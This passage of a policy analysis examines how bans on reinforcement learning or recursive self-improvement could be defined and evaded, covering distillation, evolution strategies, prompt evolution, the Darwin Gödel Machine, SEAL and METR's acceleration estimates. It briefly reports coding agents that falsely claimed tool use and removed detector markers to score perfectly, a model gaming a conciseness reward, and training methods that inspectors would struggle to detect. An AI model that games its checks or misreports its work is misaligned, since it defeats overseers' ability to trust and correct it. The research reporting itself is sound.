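Distillation can give a student model much of what RL achieved in its teacher, without any RL on the student. DeepSeek used R1 to produce training examples for smaller models that other companies had released. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the students built on Qwen models learned from about 800,000 of these examples. For comparison, DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model directly with RL. On the 2024 AIME, that model got 47.0 per cent of answers right on the first attempt, while the distilled model of the same size got 72.6 per cent.

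Distillation can work with far less data. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 920 examples from R1 raised its score on the same competition from 16.8 to 61.2 per cent. Three models of the same size, which other teams had trained with RL on 8,000 to 57,000 problems, scored 27.3, 41.9 and 50.6 per cent. On the 2025 competition, the distilled model scored 50.0 per cent and the best of the three RL models scored 33.3 per cent.

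These comparisons make distillation look like an easier way around a ban than it is, because R1 itself needed a great deal of RL. They show that a small model gains more from copying a strong teacher than from its own trial and error, but not how to make a stronger teacher. DeepSeek's researchers say that advancing further may still require RL on a larger scale. A ban might therefore slow the development of more capable models while doing little to stop existing abilities from spreading. It would also have come too late to prevent the first teachers from being made. R1's weights are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can use it to produce more examples.

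### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy improves a model without calculating how its answers depend on its parameters. The developer makes a number of copies, adds a little random noise to every parameter in each copy, and scores them all on the same tasks. The original model's parameters then move towards the noise in the high-scoring copies and away from the noise in the low-scoring ones. If F(θ) is the average reward, the same quantity that RL maximises, the direction of the update is

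(1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε],

where ε is the random noise and σ sets its size. Strictly, this is the gradient of the average reward across the model and its near neighbours. When σ is small, it is close to the policy gradient.

We can check this with the logistic example. If σ = 0.1 and there are two copies, one with ε = 1 and the other with ε = −1, their success rates are about 0.2165 and 0.1845, so the estimate is (0.2165 − 0.1845) ÷ 0.2 = 0.16. This calculation doesn't use ∇ log π. A broad definition of RL, such as training that changes a system to increase its score, would cover this procedure, but a definition based on policy gradients would not.

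Evolution strategies date from the 1960s, when an algorithm compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better. In 2017, Salimans and colleagues showed that they could rival RL at games and control tasks. Such work used models of a few million parameters at most and often needed 10,000 or more copies of the model per step, so most researchers assumed that evolution could not train a large language model.

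Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, overturned that assumption with only 30 copies per step. They trained seven models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Evolution beat GRPO and another standard RL algorithm, PPO, on every model. It raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters from 10.0 to 60.5 per cent, while the better RL method reached 32.5 per cent. On average, evolution added 36.4 percentage points and GRPO about 21.

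Later experiments have been less one-sided. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on Countdown and three sets of math problems, and GRPO won seven of eight comparisons. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) found that evolution was ahead on all four tasks when it ran for 300 steps. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave both methods the same amount of computation, and GRPO improved single answers more.

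| Experiment | Model | Task | GRPO (%) | Evolution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 56.4 | 53.0 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | Countdown | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | Countdown | 37.6 | 15.2 |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Countdown | 74.5 | 78.6 |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 68.8 | 74.0 |
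| Ba and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Average of four mathematics tests | 52.9 | 49.9 |

The first four rows suggest that evolution's large early lead owed a lot to weak RL results. With the same Qwen model and the same puzzle, GRPO reached 14.8 per cent in one laboratory and 56.4 per cent in the other. Abdi and colleagues think the difference could come from GRPO's implementation, its settings or the evaluation method. Qiu and colleagues searched for good RL settings for each model, but RL is evidently easy to run badly. Taken together, the four papers suggest that evolution usually comes within a few points of RL on small models and sometimes beats it, though the Llama result of 15.2 against 37.6 shows that it can also fail badly.

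A developer could more easily tolerate a small loss in performance on tasks that allow repeated attempts, such as breaking into a computer, where one success in many attempts may be enough. Ba and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, using either evolution or GRPO, an RL method, and tested it on six tasks. GRPO did better on a single attempt, averaging 47.1 per cent against 45.9. With 32 attempts at each problem, however, the version trained by evolution solved 80.4 per cent of problems at least once, against 77.0 for GRPO and 78.6 for the original model. RL had apparently left the model with fewer ways of solving a problem. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) finds a similar advantage for evolution over published RL methods in models of up to 32 billion parameters.

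Training a model by evolution may weaken its earlier abilities, which scores on a single task don't show. After Hoy and colleagues used evolution to train a model on four tasks in succession, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent. With GRPO, the score rose slightly to 78.3 per cent. Evolution changed the parameters roughly 90 times as much as GRPO did. Abdi and colleagues also saw earlier abilities decline. Ba and colleagues found little such forgetting and suspect that earlier results came from overfitting to small training sets. If evolution does make models forget, it might also weaken their training to refuse dangerous requests, but these experiments did not test that.

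On the other hand, evolution may be less likely to encourage cheating. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for concise answers, it sometimes learned under GRPO to produce short strings of meaningless symbols, unless they penalised it for departing too far from the original model. This did not happen with evolution, even without the penalty. They tested only one model on one simple task, so the result doesn't settle whether switching from RL would make AI safer.

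Evolution could also make a ban harder to enforce. Conventional training runs calculations backwards through the network to find the gradient, whereas evolution only runs slightly altered copies and records their scores. A monitor who could not read the code might mistake this for ordinary use of a finished model. The copies also need to exchange very little data. Because a computer can recreate the noise from a short random seed, Qiu and colleagues could rebuild each update from 30 seeds and 30 scores. Conventional training across several sites normally has to exchange about one number per parameter. A developer might therefore spread evolution across many small clusters with ordinary internet connections, provided each could hold the whole model. MIRI's treaty draft would still class this as a training run, but its inspectors would find it harder to detect.

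The experiments do not yet show that evolution could replace RL at the frontier. The largest models tested have 32 billion parameters, and the tasks are mainly puzzles, mathematics and short questions, not projects that take an agent many hours. But the method is improving quickly. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced a kind of noise, called EGGROLL, that needs much less computation and memory. It could also train systems with components that have no usable gradient, such as a calculator or a symbolic memory. Ten months later, *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) improved on it in 11 of 14 tests without using more time. A ban on RL would give laboratories a strong reason to speed up this work.

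### Improving the prompt and leaving the model alone

The remaining substitute changes no parameters. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) improves a system by evolving its prompts, the written instructions that tell a model how to approach a task. The program runs the system on a few examples, then gives a language model the transcripts, the scores and any comments, such as error messages from a compiler. The language model works out what went wrong and rewrites the instructions. If the new prompt scores higher on those examples, it joins a pool of candidates. The program keeps any prompt that is the best so far on at least one problem, which preserves useful instructions even when the prompt containing them has a mediocre average score.

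Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. GEPA scored higher on five of the six tasks. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, it scored 62.3 per cent and GRPO scored 43.3. The exception was the 2025 AIME, where GRPO scored 38 and GEPA scored 32. Across all six tasks, the model averaged 45.2 per cent without either method, 48.9 with GRPO and 54.9 with GEPA. GRPO used 24,000 trial runs on each task, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051.

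GEPA therefore seems best at teaching a system how to organise a task the model can already partly do. The AIME result suggests that instructions replace training less well when the reasoning itself is hard. Even so, a scored search over prompts may be enough to turn a mediocre agent into a useful one, and it doesn't require access to the model's weights. On GPT-4.1 Mini, whose weights OpenAI does not publish, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2 per cent. Prompts it had evolved on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points without further changes.

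A ban on RL would not cover improving a system by optimizing its prompt, and neither would most bans on training. A customer could do this after the developer had finished its work. The result is a page of text, which is easy to copy and which inspectors could not find by examining the weights.

### A definition by function

Drafters could try to cover all these methods by describing what they have in common. A ban on "any process that selects or adjusts a system by scored outcomes" would cover RL with or without a value function. It would also cover training on a model's own successes, because selecting the successes requires scoring each attempt. It would probably cover training on outcome-labelled records too, although a company could argue that it was only predicting actions.

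A ban that prohibited only selecting the best variant would miss evolution strategies, which can improve a model without keeping any of the variants they test. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on small Sudoku puzzles. For much of the run, all 30 altered copies performed worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. Suppose the original scores 50 per cent and two copies score 40 and 30. The algorithm moves the original towards the first copy's random changes and away from the second's, and the result can be better than all three. A company could therefore deny selecting anything, but the word "adjusts" would still cover what it did.

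A ban would cover GEPA if it applied to adjusting a "system", but not if it applied only to adjusting a "model", because Agrawal and colleagues treat a system's prompts and weights as a single set of things to optimise.

Distillation is the main gap. A student model that imitates R1's answers receives no score, even though RL shaped the teacher. DeepSeek curated its 800,000 examples, and the ban might cover that process if it involved scoring answers. But a company that copied a teacher's answers without checking them could say it had scored nothing. The statute could also cover training on the output of any system that was itself trained with scores. But chatbots trained with RL have written a good deal of the text now on the internet, so this addition could cover almost any model trained on recent web pages.

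Companies could also divide the work. One could generate solutions, discard the wrong ones and sell the rest as a textbook of worked answers. Another could buy the textbook and run ordinary supervised training on it. The first company scores outcomes and the second adjusts a system, so prosecutors would have to connect the two, which they could do only if the law required a record of where training data came from.

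The larger problem is that the wording would prohibit a lot of harmless work. A spam filter gives each email a score, and an engineer has to decide how high a score should send a message to the junk folder. The usual approach is to try 20 thresholds on a sample of labelled emails, count the mistakes, and keep the one with the fewest. This selects a system by scored outcomes, and so does a shop that shows customers two versions of its website and keeps the one that sells more. The wording would also prohibit one of Dailey and colleagues' other experiments, which used evolution to train a network of 60,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits.

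The wording would even prohibit some safety work. If a laboratory tests how readily two versions of a model help with bioweapons and releases the safer one, it has selected a system by its score. Regulators who favour testing before release presumably want companies to do this.

In principle, the definition could cover nearly all of machine learning. *GFT* (2026) shows that supervised fine-tuning is mathematically a form of RL. The model earns a reward of 1 for reproducing the expert's answer exactly and 0 for anything else, with extra weight for answers it was unlikely to give. In the logistic example, that weight is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, which turns the policy gradient of 0.16 into the supervised gradient of 0.8. The same argument would apply to pretraining, because it imitates text one token at a time. There is no obvious mathematical cutoff, though a judge would probably not read the statute that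 broadly.

Drafters could narrow the clause by limiting it to general-purpose systems above some level of computation or capability, which would exempt spam filters and websites. However, nearly every way of improving a large model after pretraining involves scoring something, so the clause would come close to a complete ban on developing models above the threshold. The threshold, rather than the description of the method, would then determine almost all of the law's effect.

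A more useful restriction might specify what the score measures, as ControlAI's draft bill does for skills such as attacking computer systems. Such a rule would not cover the spam filter. It would not stop a student from acquiring the skill by imitation, but an inspector could check compliance by reading the tasks and the scoring program, without having to decide whether the training algorithm counted as reinforcement learning.

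## Where ordinary AI research ends and self-improvement begins

Developers can get around a ban on reinforcement learning by switching to another method. A ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) has a different problem, which is that AI already writes most of the code at some leading laboratories and runs many of their experiments. Khanna's bill would prohibit self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, so it would have to specify how much of this work could continue.

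An ordinary case provides a useful test of any definition of self-improvement. An AI agent proposes a change to the code that will train its laboratory's next model. An engineer sees that the automated tests have passed and approves the change without reading it. The laboratory then trains the model. If a law doesn't make clear whether this is legal, companies will have to guess about something their engineers may do many times a day.

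### Three meanings of self-improvement

The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea now called recursive self-improvement in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" refers to. The answer matters for a ban because people use the term for at least three processes.

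A model can change its own parameters, for instance by writing practice material and training on it. A system can rewrite its scaffold without changing the model inside. AI can also do the research that produces a separate successor, without necessarily changing itself. The agent in the test case did only this last kind of work, so a ban on models that modify themselves would not cover it, even if agents wrote every line of the successor's training code.

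A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, divides the term into easy and hard versions. In easy RSI, AI systems replace human researchers and build better AI. In hard RSI, a system changes its own structure but keeps its memories and goals, as if a transformer replaced some of its components with a different kind of network and kept working. The post suggests that hard RSI may be impossible with neural networks. It also argues that hard RSI carries no danger of misalignment because the system's goals stay the same, but this is true only because the post defines hard RSI that way. A real system might damage its goals while rewriting itself, or start with bad ones, so a legislature would have little reason to exempt it. One commenter replies that the two versions form a continuum, and asks how small the human role must be before the process fully counts as RSI.

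*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for everything from cases where people still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it. The term applies whether the AI edits its own files or builds a new system, and whether the gains explode or soon fizzle out. Ord's examples of AI helping to build AI go back to 2016, when researchers used it to find better algorithms for training neural networks. This broad definition suits his aim of studying the mathematics of feedback, but a ban that borrowed it would prohibit work that was routine a decade ago. Ord suggests narrower restrictions, such as monthly limits on how fast capabilities grow or bans on certain approaches to RSI.

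At the other extreme, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, reserves the term for full automation, in which the process needs no human intervention. It calls the present situation "AI R&D automation", because people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. By this definition, the test case is not RSI, because the engineer intervened, even if only by pressing a button. A ban would cover nearly every AI laboratory if it used Ord's definition, but would currently cover none if it used the institute's.

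### Three systems from 2025

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which improves computer programs. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a second program that scores each new version. Google's Gemini models propose edits, the evaluator tests them, and a database keeps promising versions as starting points for more edits.

DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. A kernel is a small program that carries out one mathematical operation on a chip. The new version was 23 per cent faster on average, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up about 5 per cent of the training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up another kernel by up to 32.5 per cent and found a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of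 Google's computing capacity worldwide.

Gemini powers AlphaEvolve, and AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training, forming a feedback loop. In the terms above, this is research towards a successor. AlphaEvolve did not alter its own parameters, and people chose each problem and wrote each evaluator. The loop was also weak. If each generation cut training time by another 1 per cent, ten generations would cut it by less than 10 per cent. DeepMind's researchers called the gains moderate and said each turn of the loop took months. Engineers have always tuned kernels, and a ban on AI that helps to train its successor would forbid them to use AI for that work.

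The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues published in May 2025, rewrites its own scaffold. It began as a simple coding agent built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools for running commands and editing files. At each step, the program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads a record of a task it failed, proposes an improvement to itself, and edits its own code. If the new version still works, it takes a set of coding tests and joins the archive.

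After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems Zhang and colleagues used from SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. Its descendants had more precise editing tools, and they produced several solutions and chose between them. When the researchers replaced the model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved scaffold scored 59.5 per cent and the original one 19 per cent, so the improvements also worked with a model that had not been used to find them.

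The Darwin Gödel Machine is recursive in a strict sense, because the agent makes each change to itself. Results were worse in a comparison where the agent that wrote the changes could not itself improve. However, no parameters changed, so a ban on training would not cover the Darwin Gödel Machine or prompt evolution.

One of its runs also casts doubt on the engineer's reliance on automated tests. The agents sometimes claimed to have used tools they had not used. The researchers asked the system to fix this and measured progress with a detector that looked for special markers in the agent's logs. One version removed the markers and scored perfectly without fixing the problem.

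Self-adapting language models (SEAL), which Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT introduced in June 2025, change their own parameters. A model reads a passage, writes notes on what follows from it, and trains on those notes. The researchers then quiz the updated model without showing it the passage. They repeat this with several sets of notes for each passage, keep the sets that led to better answers, and train the model to write more like them. This combination of rejection sampling and fine-tuning can substitute for reinforcement learning.

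| What a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 |
| The passage and its own notes, before learning to write better ones | 39.7 |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 |
| The passage and its own notes, after two rounds of learning | 47.0 |

The model learned to write notes that taught it slightly more than notes from a much larger model did. But as it updated itself on one set of notes after another, it increasingly forgot what it had learned from the earlier ones.

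SEAL fits the term "self-modification" better than the other two systems, but the task it learned was remembering a passage. A ban on models that change their own parameters would cover an office assistant that learned a company's product names overnight, but not AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine, or an agent that designed a much more powerful successor.

### How much of the research AI does

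Anthropic has published the most about its own practice. Salvaggio notes that in May 2026 Anthropic said Claude had written 80 per cent of the code merged into its software. By October the figure in its filing to go public was over 90 per cent, according to Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Scribner reports in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026) that an OpenAI employee said the company had largely automated the training of experimental models, with AI running the experiments under human direction.

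Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures, because the share of code that AI writes reveals little about who decides what to build: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains the concern that AI could move from collaborating to leading by making consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. On this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in September, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

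The choice of measure would therefore determine whether a ban applied. A ban that took effect when AI wrote half of a company's code would have applied to Anthropic by May, but if the threshold were AI leading half of the research, Anthropic would still have been well below it in September. The second measure is closer to what people fear, but it requires more judgement. If an agent proposed a project and an engineer accepted the plan after a minute's thought, the company would have to decide whether the agent had led the project, and it would have an interest in the answer.

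Surveying staff may not settle such questions. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and found that the company's survey of how employees used its models provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and noted that respondents to similar surveys had given poorly calibrated estimates.

The Future of Life Institute's statement conflates different meanings of recursive self-improvement (RSI). It defines RSI as AI that can build itself, but cites Claude's share of the code as evidence that the loop is "in full swing". Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, wants Anthropic to stop its drive for RSI immediately. If RSI includes letting AI write training code, Anthropic would have to reorganise most of its engineering. If it means only AI that builds its successor unaided, Anthropic could answer that it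 has not started. Unlike a campaign, a statute would have to specify which meaning it uses.

### Measuring the acceleration

Another approach is to ask whether AI is making AI research faster, regardless of who wrote what. METR sent staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to study this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but provided free use of its models for the analysis.

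The main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends heavily on the method. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. METR says this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the choice of models also matters. The estimate was about 1.7 before Anthropic added its most recent internal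 models, and someone looking only at public models could conclude that there was a single jump and no lasting change of pace. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work.

METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

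Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress. She works at METR but did not take part in the study. Suppose that more computation and better algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total from two units to four, without any faster growth in computation, requires three units from algorithms. Researchers also need computation for experiments. If their labour and that computation matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to

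√(labour × experimental computation),

so tripling it through labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's own range at this stage is four to nine. She raises her estimate to about ten because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. That agreement is less impressive than it looks, given METR's doubts about asking staff.

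Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the credit belongs to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli is concerned with the computation that runs experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more of it. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

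labour^0.55 × experimental computation^0.45.

Doubling the rate of progress through labour alone takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If the company also doubles its experimental computation, it needs only twice as much labour. After allowing for this increase in computation, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

This dispute matters because Anthropic already uses acceleration as a threshold in its own safety policy. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when it sees or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic says in its filing that it may meet this definition imminently. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that it already has. A similar disagreement arose over an early warning threshold in the company's August risk report. In its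 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

A company can respond to such uncertainty by taking precautions early, but a prosecutor would have more trouble, because the threshold of 2 falls well inside the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and two informed analysts disagree about whether AI caused most of the acceleration or less than half. The unread change would make no detectable difference to either figure, so a law of this kind would regulate the laboratory as a whole rather than individual decisions.

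### Requiring a person to understand the change

The simplest rule for individual decisions would require human approval, as the IDAIS red line does. The engineer in the test case approved the change, so it would probably be allowed. A legislature could go further and require engineers to read and understand what they approve.

Requiring people to understand each change before approving it would turn the rule into a limit on speed. Suppose an engineer spends eight hours a day reviewing code. With 20 changes a day, each gets 24 minutes. If AI agents produce 200 changes, each gets less than two and a half minutes. The company would have to hire ten times as many reviewers, accept fewer changes, or let people approve what they had barely read. An inspector could confirm from the records that somebody approved each change, but would find it much harder to establish that they understood it.

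Even reviewers who understand each change might not foresee the combined effect on the next model, since a thousand small edits could each look harmless. Reviewers already face this problem with code written by people, but people make fewer changes and can usually explain them.

### The compounding loop

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines recursive self-improvement without mentioning human approval. An AI system must be able to improve its own architecture, training process or code enough to become meaningfully more capable. It must then use the improved version to make further improvements, which creates a "compounding feedback loop". In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* (December 2026), Krystal Jackson, who directs AI security research at this US nonprofit, asks how to separate that loop from routine work and which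 configurations call for stronger safeguards. That approach could allow rules to vary by configuration, so less would depend on a single definition.

Under the institute's definition, the change the engineer approved without reading is not recursive self-improvement (RSI) on its own. It might be the start of RSI if it made the next model meaningfully more capable and that model then improved its own successor, but nobody could know this when the engineer approved it. Reading the change would not affect its legal status, although it might well make the laboratory safer.

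An inspector would also have to decide whether the improvements were compounding. A common model, which Ord examines, makes the speed of improvement depend on the system's present capability A:

dA/dt = kA^r.

Here k is a constant and r measures the strength of the feedback. If capability quadruples, the speed of improvement stays the same when r = 0 (no feedback), doubles when r = ½, quadruples when r = 1, and increases 16-fold when r = 2. In the model, values above 1 lead to infinite capability at a finite date, though Ord expects something to stop the real process before then. AI helps to improve AI whenever r is above zero, but only the higher values describe an explosion. METR's difficulty in measuring a single change of speed suggests that nobody could estimate r reliably from a few generations of models.

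### Amodei's speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but one of his five principles for legislation is a speed limit to prevent "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He means a model that builds its successor, which builds its own successor, "without any human intervention and understanding". He treats RSI as a spectrum whose mundane end includes using models to filter data and make chip operations more efficient, which AI companies have done for years.

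Dario Amodei proposes dividing the spectrum between ordinary AI research and self-improvement with a waiting period, as quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A company with a frontier model that has significantly greater capabilities could not use it to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially.

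The phrase "human intervention and understanding" leaves the test case unclear, because the engineer intervened but did not understand the change. The waiting period avoids that question. The company may use a change written by an older model whether or not the engineer read it, but may not use one written by a new model during its waiting period, even if ten engineers studied every line. An inspector could check compliance if the company kept honest records of which model produced which code.

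Ord's results give some support for this approach. He shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time, the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, shrinks rapidly towards zero. Suppose the first generation takes 60 days and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total is

60 + 30 + 15 + … = 120 days,

so any number of generations would fit into four months. A minimum of 60 days would allow about six a year. That could still be very fast. If each generation doubled some measure of capability, six would multiply it by 64. With a minimum of 90 days there would be about four generations, and capability would rise 16-fold.

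The terms leave some room for evasion. A company could release a series of small upgrades and argue that none was significantly more capable than the last. It could also have the new model work on customers' software during the waiting period, then use the model's discoveries in the next training run. The waiting period would also slow full RSI without forbidding it. Once the period ended, the quoted terms would not require a person to take part, so a 91-day-old model could build its successor alone unless the agency had extended the wait.

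Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls the waiting period promising but too short. He modelled a rule that began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement, which is stricter than Amodei's wording. In the median result, the rule delayed AI able to fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day wait. If it kept to this throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland's model predicts median delays of about two weeks for the first milestone and four weeks for the second. He stresses that all these figures are very uncertain.

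Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years, longer than the United States' lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. On this view, exactly where RSI begins matters less, because a pause would stop both routine research and self-improvement.

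### Limiting capabilities research

Lifland also prefers a cap on the computation companies use for AI research and development. Dean and Larsen's scheme for logging and sorting every job on a company's chips shows how such a cap might work. It sorts jobs by purpose, such as capabilities research, safety research or serving customers, regardless of whether a person or an AI designed them.

The test case is fairly easy to classify under this scheme. The training run counts as capabilities work, as would any experiments that tested the change beforehand. The engineer's failure to read the change does not affect the total. A company could therefore legally automate its entire research staff if it stayed under the cap.

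A cap on experimental computation would still slow progress. In the formula Tadepalli uses, making research labour ten times as productive speeds up progress tenfold if experimental computation also grows tenfold, but only about three and a half times if a cap holds computation constant. Tadepalli concludes that his analysis supports restricting this computation. But even this smaller speed-up is larger than the one METR found at Anthropic, so a cap set at today's level might not prevent further acceleration.

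Changes with more than one purpose would be harder to classify. Suppose the agent's edit makes safety training use 10 per cent fewer chips. A reviewer might log the work as safety research, although the company could apply the same edit to the rest of its training. Such errors would only make a cap less accurate, but under a complete ban they might make an engineer a criminal.

### Measuring without banning

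Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, have introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would track self-improvement but not restrict it. The bill responds to the July 2026 letter on pacing automated AI development, which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by Whitesides' office, describes three provisions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, would track how well AI systems can research and develop later ones. Federal pre-release tests would have to examine this ability directly. Evaluators could also ask developers for their internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review and how the company calculated them.

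The engineer could keep approving unread changes under this bill, but the company might have to account for them. If the company counted every approval as a review, it would report that AI completed almost nothing unreviewed. If it counted a change as reviewed only when somebody had read it, it would report a much higher figure for the same working habits. Evaluators could notice the difference because they could ask for the method as well as the number. However, they might get this information only from companies with government testing agreements, since the bill attaches the new power to those agreements.

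The bill also gives officials no power to act on what they learn. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that three other proposals in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Such a regulator could use figures on unreviewed work when deciding whether to block a model, but it would first have to tell companies whether pressing "approve" counts as a review.

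## How fast new architectures reach the front of the field

How long a method-based ban lasts depends on how quickly replacements arrive. Researchers have been proposing replacements for the transformer almost since Google published it in June 2017. For each candidate, it helps to know when a paper first described it and when someone first used it in a system that could compete with the best. Legislators would also want to know whether the replacement is still a neural network trained using gradients, because a ban on that broader class would then cover it even if a ban on transformers did not.

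The transformer set records in machine translation in the 2017 paper that introduced it. By October 2018, BERT, a transformer from Google, led the main tests of language understanding.

### State-space models and hybrids

In a transformer, each token draws on the earlier ones through a calculation called attention. A text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons, so 1,000 tokens need about 500,000 and 100,000 tokens need about five billion. A state-space model avoids this by reading the text once and keeping a running summary of fixed size, called the state h. For each new token x it calculates

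h_new = A·h_old + B·x and output = C·h_new,

where training sets A, B and C. A text of 100,000 tokens then takes 100,000 updates. The drawback is that a summary of fixed size loses details, such as a phone number from the third page, that attention could look up.

Albert Gu and colleagues at Stanford published S4, an influential early state space model, in October 2021. It handled long sequences well but was weak at language. In December 2023, Gu and Tri Dao released Mamba, which updates its memory differently depending on the current token, so it can store a name and ignore a filler word. Mamba matched transformers of the same size, but only in tests of models with up to about three billion parameters.

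Developers then combined the two designs. AI21 Labs released Jamba, which uses attention in one of every eight layers and Mamba in the rest, in March 2024. Tencent's much larger hybrid, Hunyuan TurboS, ranked close to the best general models when it appeared in early 2025, about 40 months after S4 and 14 months after Mamba.

Since then, developers have moved in both directions. In January 2025 the Chinese company MiniMax released a large model that mostly used linear attention, which is closely related to the state-space method. MiniMax returned to full attention that October because the linear layers, which need less compute, had done worse at multi-step reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, uses linear attention in three out of four layers.

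All these models use gradient-based training, but it is unclear whether a model with attention in only one of every eight layers would still count as a transformer. The leading American laboratories do not publish the architectures of their best models, so outsiders cannot tell how far they have moved towards hybrids.

### Diffusion language models

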